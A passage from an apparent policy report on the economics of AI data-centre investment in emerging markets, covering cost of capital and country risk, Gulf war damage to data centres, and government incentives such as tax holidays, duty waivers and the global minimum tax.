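| Vietnam | 2.56% | 3.90% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Kenya | 6.37% | 9.71% | 17.9% | 15.1% |

The last column assumes that lenders charge the base rate plus the default spread plus two percentage points, and it ignores tax. In the earlier cost example, the 2.2-point gap between the Emirates and Brazil would add about $0.7 million a year per megawatt, slightly more than the American electricity bill.

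These premiums are rough. Countries with the same rating get the same figure, so Kenya, Egypt and Pakistan are all at 9.71%. Pakistan's premium was 12.02% in the previous year's edition (NYU Stern, 2025) and fell mainly because Moody's raised the country's rating by one step. A hyperscaler with sites in thirty countries can also absorb a loss in one of them, so it may add less than the full premium.

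### Currency risk, dollar contracts and guarantees

If investors expect prices to rise faster in Egypt than in the United States, they expect the Egyptian pound to lose value, and they want a higher return in pounds to make up for it. Damodaran's method adjusts the dollar return for the difference in inflation:

return in pounds = (1 + return in dollars) × (1 + Egyptian inflation) ÷ (1 + US inflation) − 1

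With expected inflation of 7.78% in Egypt and 2.24% in the United States, a required return of 17.9% in dollars becomes 24.3% in Egyptian pounds. A company whose prices keep up with inflation also earns more pounds, so the higher figure isn't an extra cost in itself. The danger is a sudden fall in the pound, especially for a company that owes dollars and earns pounds.

Suppose a data centre collects rents worth $100 million a year, spends $20 million on local running costs and owes its lenders $50 million a year in dollars. If it earns its rents in local currency and that currency loses 40% against the dollar, rents fall to $60 million and running costs to $12 million. The remaining $48 million is less than the $50 million it owes. If tenants pay in dollars, the centre has $88 million left to pay its lenders. The Nigerian naira fell further than the currency in this example, losing about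 70% of its dollar value between mid-2023 and early 2024.

Charging rent in dollars only moves the currency risk to the tenant. Microsoft can bear it easily, but a Nigerian start-up whose customers pay in naira may stop paying the rent if the naira falls. An operator with hyperscale tenants can therefore borrow more cheaply than one with local tenants in the same city.

Guarantees reduce the country risk premium more directly. The World Bank Group's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency insures investors and lenders against expropriation, war, broken government contracts and blocked currency transfers, but not against a fall in the exchange rate. Its fee averages about 1% of the insured sum a year. Lenders to a Kenyan project charge 6.37 percentage points for default risk. If a guarantee led them to drop four of those points, the loan would cost three points less after the fee, and the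 cost of capital would fall from 15.1% to 13.6%. In the Emirates, lenders charge only 0.42 points for default risk, so the guarantee would cost more than it saved.

Taieb and colleagues recommend such guarantees, along with public co-financing, for countries with little AI investment. The calculations support this for countries like Kenya, but a 13.6% cost of capital would still deter most developers of large AI campuses.

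### What investors fear over twenty years

A government that wants a project has to offer good terms before construction. Once the building is finished, the owner can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or power prices without losing the project. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in the 1970s, with mines and oil wells in mind. It explains why investors pay close attention to how governments treated earlier investors.

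India's dispute with Vodafone shows that a government can change tax law after a deal is done. The British phone company bought an Indian operator in 2007 through an offshore company, and the tax authorities demanded more than $2 billion. India's Supreme Court ruled for Vodafone in January 2012. Parliament then rewrote the law to cover past deals, and dropped the change only in 2021.

In 2018 Nigeria's central bank ordered MTN, a South African phone company, to return $8.1 billion in profits that it had sent abroad over several years. The two sides settled for $53 million four months later, but any investor in Nigeria now has to allow for the possibility of a similar order. Data centre investors also face the more ordinary risk that power prices will rise. Malaysia's new tariff of July 2025 raised the price of power for many large users soon after developers had committed to sites there.

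How well a contract protects an investor depends partly on the courts that enforce it. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* estimated that enforcing a simple commercial contract took 1,445 days in India and 164 in Singapore. The Bank has since ended that series, after finding that staff had altered some other countries' data. Foreign investors often avoid local courts by agreeing to settle disputes before arbitrators in London or Singapore, whose decisions most countries have promised to enforce. Abu Dhabi created a financial zone with its own courts, which apply English common law and hear cases in English.

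AI data centres are somewhat less exposed to the obsolescing bargain than mines. About two-thirds of the money in the earlier example goes on chips and servers, which the owner replaces roughly every five years. A government that breaks its promises may therefore lose the next round of spending. This protects a hyperscaler that owns its chips much more than a landlord, whose money is all in the building.

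### What a data-protection law does for a cloud customer

If a European bank processes its customers' records in a data centre outside Europe, EU law requires it to keep them protected there. If the European Commission has accepted the host country's law as adequate, as it has for Argentina, Uruguay and South Korea, the bank can send the records without further steps. Otherwise it has to sign special contract terms and assess whether the host country's authorities could access the data. Many companies would rather choose another location than pay lawyers for that assessment.

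A good data-protection law sets out who may see the data, when a company must report a leak, and which regulator hears complaints. Taieb and colleagues expect this to strengthen investors' confidence, and the AIIPI gives data protection its third-largest weight. Such a law helps a country attract cloud and AI services more than model training, because a data centre that runs a hospital's software holds many personal records, while one that trains models on public text holds few.

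Data stored abroad may be subject to demands from more than one government. An American cloud company must hand over data it controls when an American court validly orders it to, wherever the data is stored. Host governments also make demands. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, for example, lets the authorities require companies to store some data inside the country and to supply user information. By contrast, a draft law that Saudi Arabia proposed in 2025 would allow a foreign government's data to remain under that government's own law while stored on Saudi soil. This would suit customers who want to use the Gulf's electricity but do not trust its courts.

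Rules that require companies to store data locally have mixed effects. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to keep payment data only in India, and in 2021 it barred Mastercard, which had not complied, from taking on new customers there for nearly a year. Such a rule brings some data centres to a country with hundreds of millions of customers, but companies may stop serving a small country that imposes one.

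### Predictability or democracy?

The AIIPI supports the claim that good government attracts AI investment, since government effectiveness has the second-largest weight. Citizens' political voice (3.66%) and political stability (3.60%) have much smaller weights. The index counts deals in AI companies, though, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of data centres.

The table below compares the six emerging markets from the earlier ranking of foreign data-centre announcements. The freedom scores, from 0 to 100, come from the 2025 edition of the ratings of political rights and civil liberties by Freedom House, an American organisation.

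| Country | Freedom score | Country risk premium | Minimum announced in 2025, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 72 | 3.24% | 1.8% |
| Thailand | 34 | 2.07% | 1.6% |
| South Korea | 81 | 0.64% | 1.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 0.64% | 1.0% |
| Malaysia | 53 | 1.55% | 0.9% |
| India | 63 | 2.85% | 0.4% |

Neither freedom nor the risk premium is consistently related to investment in these countries. The Emirates and South Korea are at opposite ends of the freedom scale and received almost the same share. Vietnam, which scores 20 for freedom and has a higher premium than any country in the table, attracted Amkor's chip plant, worth about 1% of Vietnam's GDP. The comparison is limited because all of these countries had already met investors' criteria, whatever those are, while many unfree countries receive no investment.

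Older research on foreign investment of all kinds helps to separate the two ideas. Nathan Jensen found in 2003 that democracies attracted up to 70% more FDI relative to GDP than authoritarian states. The same year, Quan Li and Adam Resnick studied 53 developing countries in *Reversal of Fortunes* and concluded that democracy attracts investors by improving the protection of property, but that among countries that protect property equally well, the more democratic ones received less investment. Li and Resnick's result fits AI investment in the Gulf better, since the Emirates combine secure property for foreign companies with almost no political voice.

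The difference makes sense if investors mostly fear surprises. The think tank Bruegel cites a classic definition of political risk as change in the business environment that is hard to anticipate. Both elections and rulers who answer to no one can bring surprises. Many overall risk ratings hide the distinction because they average democratic accountability with corruption, bureaucratic quality, and war.

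State backing can partly substitute for strong institutions. When a government-controlled company owns part of a project, the government loses money if it raises the project's taxes or cuts off its power. The Emirates also depend on the United States for chips and defence, which gives them a strong reason to treat American companies well. But a partner that also writes the rules can settle any dispute in its own favour, so the protection lasts only as long as the two sides want the same thing. Vietnam and Kenya also couldn't afford state backing on a similar scale.

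### The Gulf's plans before the war

The Gulf states entered 2026 with some of the most ambitious AI plans outside the United States and China. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi planned to reach 5 gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a company controlled by the Emirates' national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

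The project was part of a political bargain. The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centres in return for access to American chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Saudi Arabia set up Humain the same month and planned nearly 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. In December, Qatar's new AI company announced a $20 billion venture with Brookfield.

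Foreign direct investment also rose in 2025, according to UNCTAD, to $48 billion from $46 billion in the Emirates and to $33 billion from $21 billion in Saudi Arabia. The two countries' risk premiums in the first table were among the lowest of any emerging market, but they are based on the chance that a government fails to repay its debts. Damodaran's presentation names Saudi Arabia as a country with low default risk but high political risk.

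### What the attacks damaged

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against several neighbouring countries. Amazon first said that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the Emirates and caused a fire. On 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, it confirmed on its status page that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage and power loss.

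The outages spread to banks and payment services (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). Amazon warned customers that repairs would be slow (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone attacks disrupted its Bahrain service again in late March, and it helped customers move to servers elsewhere in the world (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). Its status page still listed disruption in the region in September. Cloud companies spread their sites so that customers can survive the loss of one, but this helps little when several go down in the same week.

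It is less certain that Iran aimed at the data centres in Bahrain than in the Emirates. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank critical of US military policy, argues that American military use of the centres made them targets. In April, Iran's armed forces directly threatened an AI project, Stargate, in a video with a map of what they said was its site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. It is near an air base that hosts American troops. None of the sources from later in the year reports damage to the campus.

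The Emirates' alliance with the United States brought them chips and partners, but it also made the project a target. A country with less American involvement might have been safer, but it probably would not have attracted the campus.

### How investors and governments responded

By September the Emirates were considering replacing the single campus with data centres in several places, some underground, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. They were also looking at air defences, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. The first phase would go ahead with modifications. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

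Spreading the sites out limits what one attack can destroy, but it makes them less suitable for training large models. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would add to the budget or the timetable.

Construction of the first phase kept close to a peacetime pace. In December 2026, Khazna, the G42 company that builds the campus, announced that it had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was starting tests and preparing for the next phase. The announcement came nearly 19 months after the campus was unveiled. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had estimated 22 months from approval to operation, before allowing for the war. But 200 megawatts is only 4% of the planned campus, and at the ratio given by Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes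 Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, that capacity would need about 100,000 chips, almost three times what Washington approved for G42 in 2025.

*How the Iran Conflict Affected Country Risk in Israel and the UAE* (Trifonov, 2026) tracked long-term Emirati and Israeli government bonds daily from 27 February to 13 March and found only small overall changes in their risk premiums, though the period is short and the analysis brief. Kamakura's *Update to Regional Credit Risk Analysis* (2026) looked at companies in nine countries and found that the chance of default jumped in March, then mostly fell back by April. The exceptions were Qatar, where attacks had damaged gas export plants, and Japan and South Korea, which import much of their energy.

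Bond prices are a poor measure of the risk to a data centre near an air base, because Abu Dhabi can repay its debts even if a drone wrecks the building. If an owner thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a strike that destroys half the centre's value, the expected loss is 1% of its value a year, more than the Emirates' country risk premium of 0.64%. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owner has to buy special cover or bear the loss.

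The war raised costs outside the region too. Interest on ten-year American government debt rose from 4.0% to 4.3% between 27 February and 23 March, according to *Impact of the Middle East Conflict on Cost of Capital Assumptions* (2026) by Kroll, an American valuation firm. That raises the base rate for financing data centres everywhere, and in the earlier cost example it adds about $0.09 million per megawatt a year, nearly as much as staff costs. Kroll did not change its estimate of the extra return investors require for holding American shares.

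Technology companies gave no public sign of leaving the Gulf. In *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, an article for an Abu Dhabi newspaper, Combs (2026) reported that speakers at a June forum said major firms would not leave. However, firms with chips on order and partners in government would be unlikely to announce plans to leave. The danger had not passed by July, when S&P Global's *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2026) described a sustained confrontation between the United States and Iran that stopped short of war.

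UNCTAD is more pessimistic. It found that investors had suspended or cancelled many projects in the region, and it expects conflict to help keep real investment subdued in 2026. Its country figures end with 2025, so they can't show how much of this disruption affected data centres. A state that pays for its own campus can keep building through a war, but a foreign operator that has to persuade lenders may not be able to. The damage is therefore more likely to be in projects that are never announced.

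The effects could reach other emerging markets because the Gulf invests abroad. The Emirates sent $63 billion of FDI abroad in 2025, more than they received. Their funds can't invest the money now spent on air defences, repairs and underground halls in data centres elsewhere.

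## What do governments offer investors, and does it work?

Governments compete for AI investment with tax holidays, duty-free equipment, sites with electricity, state capital, public contracts and rules that keep data inside the country. Most investors who receive tax breaks would probably have come without them. Faster access to electricity, cheaper finance and relief from import taxes that rival countries don't charge seem more likely to change an investor's decision. Data centres bring few permanent jobs, so a government can easily pay more for one than it gets back.

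### What each offer is worth to an investor

The table applies each offer to one megawatt of the American data centre in the earlier cost example, which costs $9.63 million a year.

| Offer | Yearly value to the owner ($ million) |
|---|---|
| State fund supplies half the money at 5%, replacing investors who want 10% | 0.77 |
| No import duty on chips and servers, instead of 10% | 0.75 |
| Power one year sooner | 0.65 |
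| No profits tax, instead of 20% | 0.45 |
| Electricity at half the American price | 0.30 |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre loses $543 million from a year's delay. The figure for faster power is that loss spread over twelve years at their 6% cost of capital. Free land is worth little on its own, but land with a finished substation could avoid that delay.

The tax holiday is worth only $0.45 million if the centre earns the 8% that its investors require. At mid-2026 prices, a megawatt brings in about $24 million a year, or about $16.6 million in profit after electricity, staff and depreciation. Exempting that profit from a 20% tax would be worth $3.3 million. Tax holidays therefore give the most to projects that are profitable enough to go ahead anyway. A duty waiver is worth the same however much the centre earns, and it helps when the owner is spending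 the most.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for such a lucrative industry. They prefer fast reviews for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. A government that can shorten the wait for approval can ask for something in return.

### India's exemption until 2047

India's finance minister proposed a tax exemption for foreign cloud companies on 1 February 2026. According to Taxscan (2026), an Indian tax news site, the exemption would remove the risk that tax authorities could treat a foreign company's servers in India as a "permanent establishment" (a taxable presence) and claim tax on part of its profits.

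The Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) describes a tax exemption for foreign companies' income from cloud services sold worldwide from Indian data centres. The foreign company has to buy the data-centre services from an Indian company and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, and both of those companies pay normal tax. If the Indian data-centre company belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15% on its costs without detailed checks.

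Suppose the Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year. It charges its foreign parent $115 million and pays about $3.8 million in tax on its $15 million profit, at a rate of roughly 25%. If the parent sells the computing abroad for $200 million, India doesn't tax the remaining $85 million.

According to Legal 500, a legal directory, the exemption applies only if the government has formally listed the company and the electronics ministry has listed the data centre. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* gave the start date as 1 April 2026, subject to Parliament passing the year's Finance Bill. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) discusses the exemption among the arrangements that governments use to attract AI investment.

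For a company that already kept its taxable presence out of India, the exemption mainly provides certainty. That can still matter, because India has a history of changing tax law after a deal, as it did with Vodafone. But a future parliament could also change the exemption, and India will hold four general elections before it expires in March 2047 if each parliament serves its full term.

### Brazil's duty-free equipment

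Brazil's Redata scheme lowers the price of computing equipment for data centres by suspending import tax, a tax on manufactured goods and two social contributions. Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Lower House Approves Bill on Tax Incentive for Data Processing Centers* (2026) reports that the suspension lasts five years and becomes a permanent zero rate once a company has installed the equipment and met its commitments. One commitment is to set aside at least 10% of processing capacity, which the original version of the scheme reserved for the domestic market.

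Redata took a year to become law. The government first created it in September 2025 through a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress never voted on the measure, so the government's supporters put its content into an ordinary bill, according to the Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The president signed the bill on 15 September 2026. *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters* (Peduzzi, 2026) reported that companies still had to wait for further rules on how to qualify.

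Brazil's government expects Redata to cost R$5.2 billion (about $1 billion) in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years. The drop probably reflects a wider reform that in 2027 begins to replace several of the taxes Redata suspends. After that, companies might have paid less tax on equipment even without Redata.

The energy condition became looser before the final vote. The Brazilian law firm BMA (2026) notes that the text allows "renewable or low-emission" sources, which leaves room for natural gas, and that the energy minister publicly argued for including gas. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports that critics concerned with the lands of Indigenous and other traditional communities consider the environmental safeguards vague.

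ByteDance announced its Brazilian campus before the law passed. The site is in an export zone in Ceará that already suspended many of the same taxes, so the company needed Redata less.

### Thailand's Board of Investment

Thailand's Board of Investment can exempt a data centre from profits tax for up to eight years and from import duty on machinery. It can also let a foreign company own the land for its project and bring in skilled staff more easily. Investors apply separately for each project, which lets the Board attach conditions.

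Foreign companies applied to invest 1.37 trillion baht (about $40.6 billion) in Thailand in the first half of 2026, 80% more than a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI boom drives 80% surge in Thailand investment bids*). Digital projects made up 1.12 trillion baht of all applications. In May, Thailand's Board of Investment approved an 842-billion-baht expansion by TikTok, equal to three-quarters of that digital total.

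These figures can't show that the incentives worked, because the Board offered similar exemptions for years before the boom, and companies were looking for sites across South-East Asia during it. The later pause on 49 building sites also shows that the Board's power is limited. It can waive taxes, but local authorities control building permits and utilities control grid connections.

### State money for data centres, factories and start-ups

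MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund set up in 2024 by the state investor Mubadala and G42, spends heavily abroad, on projects such as the $43 billion French campus and on stakes in companies such as OpenAI. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, mainly brings foreign companies into the kingdom. In 2025 it announced an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon, a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI, and a venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

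Humain still depends on American export licences. The chips the US approved for it in 2025 would use about 63 megawatts, an eighth of what the xAI centre alone would need.

A state partner can lower a project's cost of capital (first row of the table above). If the state's fund invests $22 million per megawatt and accepts a 5% return instead of 10%, it gives up about $1.1 million per megawatt in the first year. It also shares the loss if the chips sit idle. The World Bank warns that governments making too many such deals may take on much of the financial and technological risk while companies keep most of the return. Abu Dhabi can absorb a bad investment of this size more easily than a government that borrows at 10%.

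Governments pay an even larger share of the cost of some chip factories. India's national government agreed to cover 50% of the cost of Micron's $2.75 billion packaging plant in Gujarat, and the state government agreed to cover 20%. The plant would create up to 5,000 direct jobs, so the public cost is about $385,000 per job. India's 2026 budget also raised the allocation for makers of electronic components from about ₹22,000 crore to ₹40,000 crore (roughly $4.5 billion), after 149 companies applied.

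Start-ups need smaller sums. A public programme in India rents chips to researchers and young companies for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, so a company doesn't have to raise money for hardware before it has customers.

### Public purchases

A government can also be a start-up's first large customer. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* estimates that public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries averages 13% of GDP, or about $5.4 trillion a year, and that AI is a small part of it. At that rate, half a percent of public purchasing in a country with a GDP of $100 billion would be $65 million a year, far more than most African AI start-ups have ever raised. Investors can treat a signed contract as evidence that a product sells, but a government that pays a year late can bankrupt a small supplier.

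Government contracts can also give companies data. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. Companies whose contracts came with more surveillance data later developed more commercial software than those with less. Contracts with hospitals or tax offices could give companies a similar advantage, though the Chinese case also shows the harm to privacy.

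### Rules that data stay at home

A rule that data must be stored inside the country raises an investor's expected revenue by guaranteeing local demand. If banks have to keep their records in the country, for example, a data-centre developer there can sign them as tenants before building. But the banks can then no longer choose a cheaper or more reliable site abroad.

The demand guaranteed by local data storage rules may be small. Suppose a country has ten million bank customers with one gigabyte of records each. Three copies would take up 30 petabytes, which would fit on about 1,500 large hard drives in a few racks. An AI campus uses thousands of racks. Storage rules can support a modest local industry, but they can't fill a large campus unless companies also have to do their computing in the country.

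A 2014 study by ECIPE, a European think tank that favours free trade, used an economic model to estimate the effect of requiring companies to keep data in the country. It found that total domestic investment would fall by 1.4% in India, 2.3% in Indonesia, 3.1% in Vietnam and 4.2% in Brazil, because data services would cost more. The study predates the AI boom and its results depend on assumptions about costs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the size.

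Indonesia shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of data localisation rules on investment. A 2012 regulation required providers of public services to keep data centres in the country, and Google and Amazon announced cloud sites there while it was in force. The government relaxed the rule for most private companies in 2019, and Microsoft announced a site in 2021. All three may have wanted to enter a market of more than 270 million people under either rule.

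### How the global minimum tax weakens a tax holiday

Under an international agreement of 2021, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on profits in each country. If a group pays less, a government can charge the difference:

top-up tax = (15% − tax rate paid) × (profit − allowance for staff and assets)

Under the global minimum tax, a factory that earns a profit of $100 million, pays no other tax on it and has an allowance of $50 million owes 15% of the remaining $50 million, or $7.5 million. The allowance is a percentage of payroll plus a percentage of the book value of buildings and equipment. In 2026 the rates are 9.4% for payroll and 7.4% for assets, and both fall to 5% by 2033.

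Data centres have few staff but very expensive equipment, so the allowance can protect most of an ordinary profit. The table shows one megawatt of capacity, with $40 million of assets on the books, in a country that has waived a 20% profits tax.

| $ million a year | Centre earning 8% on its assets | Centre at mid-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 3.20 | 16.60 |
| Allowance (7.4% of assets) | 2.96 | 2.96 |
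| Top-up tax | 0.04 | 2.05 |
| Value of the holiday before top-up | 0.64 | 3.32 |
| Value left after top-up | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The top-up tax removes about 6% of the tax holiday's value for the ordinary data centre and 62% for the very profitable one. A software company with large profits and hardly any equipment would lose the most.

The host country can collect the tax first if it has passed a domestic top-up tax, as the Emirates, Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Vietnam and Brazil have. Otherwise, the group's home country can usually collect it. A host without a top-up tax may therefore be giving money to a foreign treasury instead of to the investor.

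In January 2026, the countries in the agreement accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement for American groups. Once they write it into their laws, other governments will no longer charge top-up tax on profits that American groups earn outside their borders, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. The arrangement doesn't affect domestic top-up taxes, so an American company in Thailand owes the same $7.5 million as a German one would.

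| Owner of a factory with $100 million of untaxed profit and a $50 million allowance | Host has a domestic top-up tax | Host has none |
|---|---|---|
| European group | $7.5 million to the host | $7.5 million to the home country |
| American group | $7.5 million to the host | No top-up tax, but up to $12.6 million to the United States |

The $12.6 million is the most the American tax on foreign profits would take. An American group combines its profits and tax credits from all foreign countries, so taxes it has paid in Germany or Japan can reduce the American bill on untaxed profit in a host country. A tax holiday can therefore still benefit Google or Microsoft in a country without a domestic top-up tax.

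Governments have begun to redesign their offers. Thailand lets affected companies trade the remaining years of a full tax exemption for twice as many years at half the normal rate, up to a maximum of ten. A company with the same $100 million annual profit and $50 million allowance, and five exempt years left, would pay $7.5 million a year in top-up tax if it kept the exemption, then $20 million a year at the normal 20% rate, for a total of $137.5 million over ten years. At the half rate, it would pay $10 million in profits tax and $2.5 million in top-up tax each year, for a total of $125 million.

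The minimum tax covers only taxes on profits, so it doesn't affect Redata's relief from import and sales taxes. India's exemption is probably also mostly unaffected. The Indian data-centre company pays about 25% on its profit, and the exempt income belongs to a different company, which is likely to be treated under the rules as earning it outside India.

### Would the investors have come anyway?

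*Tax and Non-Tax Incentives and Investments* (2013), by the World Bank economist Sebastian James, compiles surveys asking companies that had invested in a country whether they would have done so without the incentives. The share saying yes was 98% in Rwanda, 93% in Uganda, 85% in Vietnam, 81% in Thailand (in 1999), 61% in Kenya and 37% in El Salvador. Companies that want to keep a tax break have a reason to exaggerate its importance, which makes the high shares more convincing. But the surveys missed every company that stayed away because the offer was too small.

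Some studies compare countries over time instead of surveying companies. Alexander Klemm and Stefan Van Parys studied more than 40 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa from 1985 to 2004. Longer tax holidays were associated with more foreign direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean but not in Africa, and total private investment did not rise in either region. The extra foreign money may have replaced domestic investment or gone into buying existing companies. Van Parys and James studied twelve African countries that use the CFA franc and found no clear effect from tax holidays, but stronger legal guarantees for foreign investors and simpler tax systems were associated with more investment.

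American states provide more evidence because they compete openly for the same projects. In 2018, Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, reviewed 34 estimates of how often incentives change where a company locates. *Plan of Record*, a project page from the American Institute for Economic Research, gives his range as 2% to 25%, with a median of 12.7%. At the median, a state pays about seven companies that would have come anyway for each one it wins over.

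Two US state reviews reached very different estimates of how much tax exemptions attract data centres. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025) attributes 30% of Georgia's data centres to the state's sales-tax exemption for their equipment. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Both figures involve judgement, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the exemptions. Taxes should matter more in a choice between neighbouring states, where power and customers are similar, than in one between Brazil and India.

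The size of an incentive helps to explain whether it affects where companies invest. Brookings, an American think tank, found that state incentives equalled about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres and 62% in counties with colocation centres. It concludes that power, land and fibre decide where hyperscale centres go, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation, which creates the fewest jobs.

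There is no comparable study for emerging markets, but the timing of projects gives some evidence. When India's government explained the new exemption in February 2026, it counted nearly $70 billion of data-centre investment already under way and another $90 billion announced. The exemption can't have caused the investment already under way, unless companies had expected it. A convincing test would compare the change in India's announcements after April 2026 with the change in similar countries that offered no new incentives.

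### What the host pays and what it gets

Permanent jobs are the weakest benefit governments get in return for incentives. Suppose a government waives a 10% duty on $3 billion of chips for a 100-megawatt data centre that employs 100 people. If the centre would have come anyway, the waiver costs $300 million, or $3 million per job, and the same amount again about five years later, when the owner replaces the chips. If the waiver attracted the centre, the government lost no duty, because the chips would not otherwise have been imported.

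Actual subsidies per job are of a similar size. AIER's page cites an estimate of $1.4 million per data-centre job in Illinois from Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against secretive subsidies. According to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Trigger Billions In Tax Incentives*, one Microsoft centre there received more than $38 million in tax exemptions and created 20 permanent jobs. Construction employs far more people for a few years. Georgia's auditors credited the state's exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs in operations.

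Tax receipts recover part of the cost of these exemptions. In fiscal year 2025, Georgia collected $34.6 million from construction and $6.9 million from operations that its auditors attributed to the exemption. A 2024 audit in Virginia found that the state got back 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of sales tax it gave up, a better return than on most of its sales-tax exemptions. If that figure is based on the earlier estimate that 90% of the investment needed the exemption, using Georgia's estimate of 30% would cut it to 16 cents.

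The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, rejects this way of counting. It argues that servers are production equipment, like metalworking machines, and that 46 of the 50 states either exempt factory machinery automatically or have no sales tax. It therefore sees the exemption for servers as correcting a distortion in the tax system. The argument has some force in emerging markets too, since most have a value-added tax that already refunds businesses for the tax on their equipment. It is weaker as a defence of profits-tax holidays or exemptions from import duties, which a government may depend on for revenue.

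Local suppliers can gain more than employees. Thailand's Board of Investment expects the projects it has approved to buy 386 billion baht (about $11 billion) of local materials a year and create more than 82,000 jobs. These forecasts cover all industries, not only data centres, and the agency that made them also promotes the projects. Data centres import their chips and much of their power and cooling equipment, so their local purchases are mostly building work, electricity and maintenance.

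*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) measures the wider effects of data centres on American communities. Simply comparing areas would be misleading because companies may build in places that were already growing. The paper therefore uses a shift-share design, which predicts each area's data-centre growth from its earlier characteristics and nationwide trends, then relates local changes to that predicted growth. Areas with more data centres had lasting gains in jobs and businesses, though the effect on total payroll was less clear. House prices and water use also rose, and electricity prices rose later.

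The evidence on how data centres affect electricity prices is mixed. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) covers American states from 2019 to 2024 and isolates data-centre growth unrelated to local conditions. It estimates that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%, and that the total reduction over the period was 6% for the average customer. This may be because a grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, while a full grid has to pay for new plants and lines. If so, data centres could start to raise prices as they use up the spare capacity.

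That turning point could come early in a fast-growing economy. The host also pays directly if the state utility gives data centres a discount. A 100-megawatt centre uses about 709 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour costs $7.1 million. If the centre has 100 permanent staff, that is $71,000 per job a year, more than most of the staff are likely to earn.

### Subsidies, adoption or clusters?

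UNCTAD advises developing countries not to compete through large subsidies that many of them can't sustain. By its figures, subsidies to individual companies worldwide rose from $271 billion in 2015–2019 to $779 billion in 2020–2024. In its 2026 survey of 99 investment-promotion agencies, 30% named subsidies or industrial policy in major economies among the three outside factors that most affected investment in their country. The contest is uneven, since the $300 million duty waiver in the example above would be about 1.5% of Kenya's yearly tax revenue but well under 0.1% of France's.

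Competing governments' incentives can also cancel each other out. If Malaysia and Thailand both offer a tax holiday to an investor who would have chosen Malaysia anyway, Malaysia still gets the data centre but collects less tax. The World Bank calls this risk a race to the bottom and notes that many developing countries already have worsening budgets and growing debts. Secrecy makes the problem worse. A separate Brookings article describes how companies' confidential site searches set American states and towns against each other and rush officials into deals. Fortune (2026), citing Good Jobs First, reports that at least 14 states did not disclose how much revenue they lost to data-centre tax breaks.

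*Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, from the American think tank the Center for Global Development, argues that governments with high debts have little room for costly AI industrial policy and often measure its full cost poorly. It recommends that they instead improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly recommends cheap, specialised "small AI" adapted to local languages over frontier models.

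Unlike a tax holiday, spending on AI adoption provides reliable internet service and trained workers, which are useful even if no foreign investor arrives. It may also attract investment indirectly. Graf and colleagues expect that early gains from using AI will strengthen links between researchers, start-ups and infrastructure companies, and then increase exports of AI services. Such spending suits AI start-ups, which look for paying customers, but does much less to attract a hyperscaler whose users are abroad.

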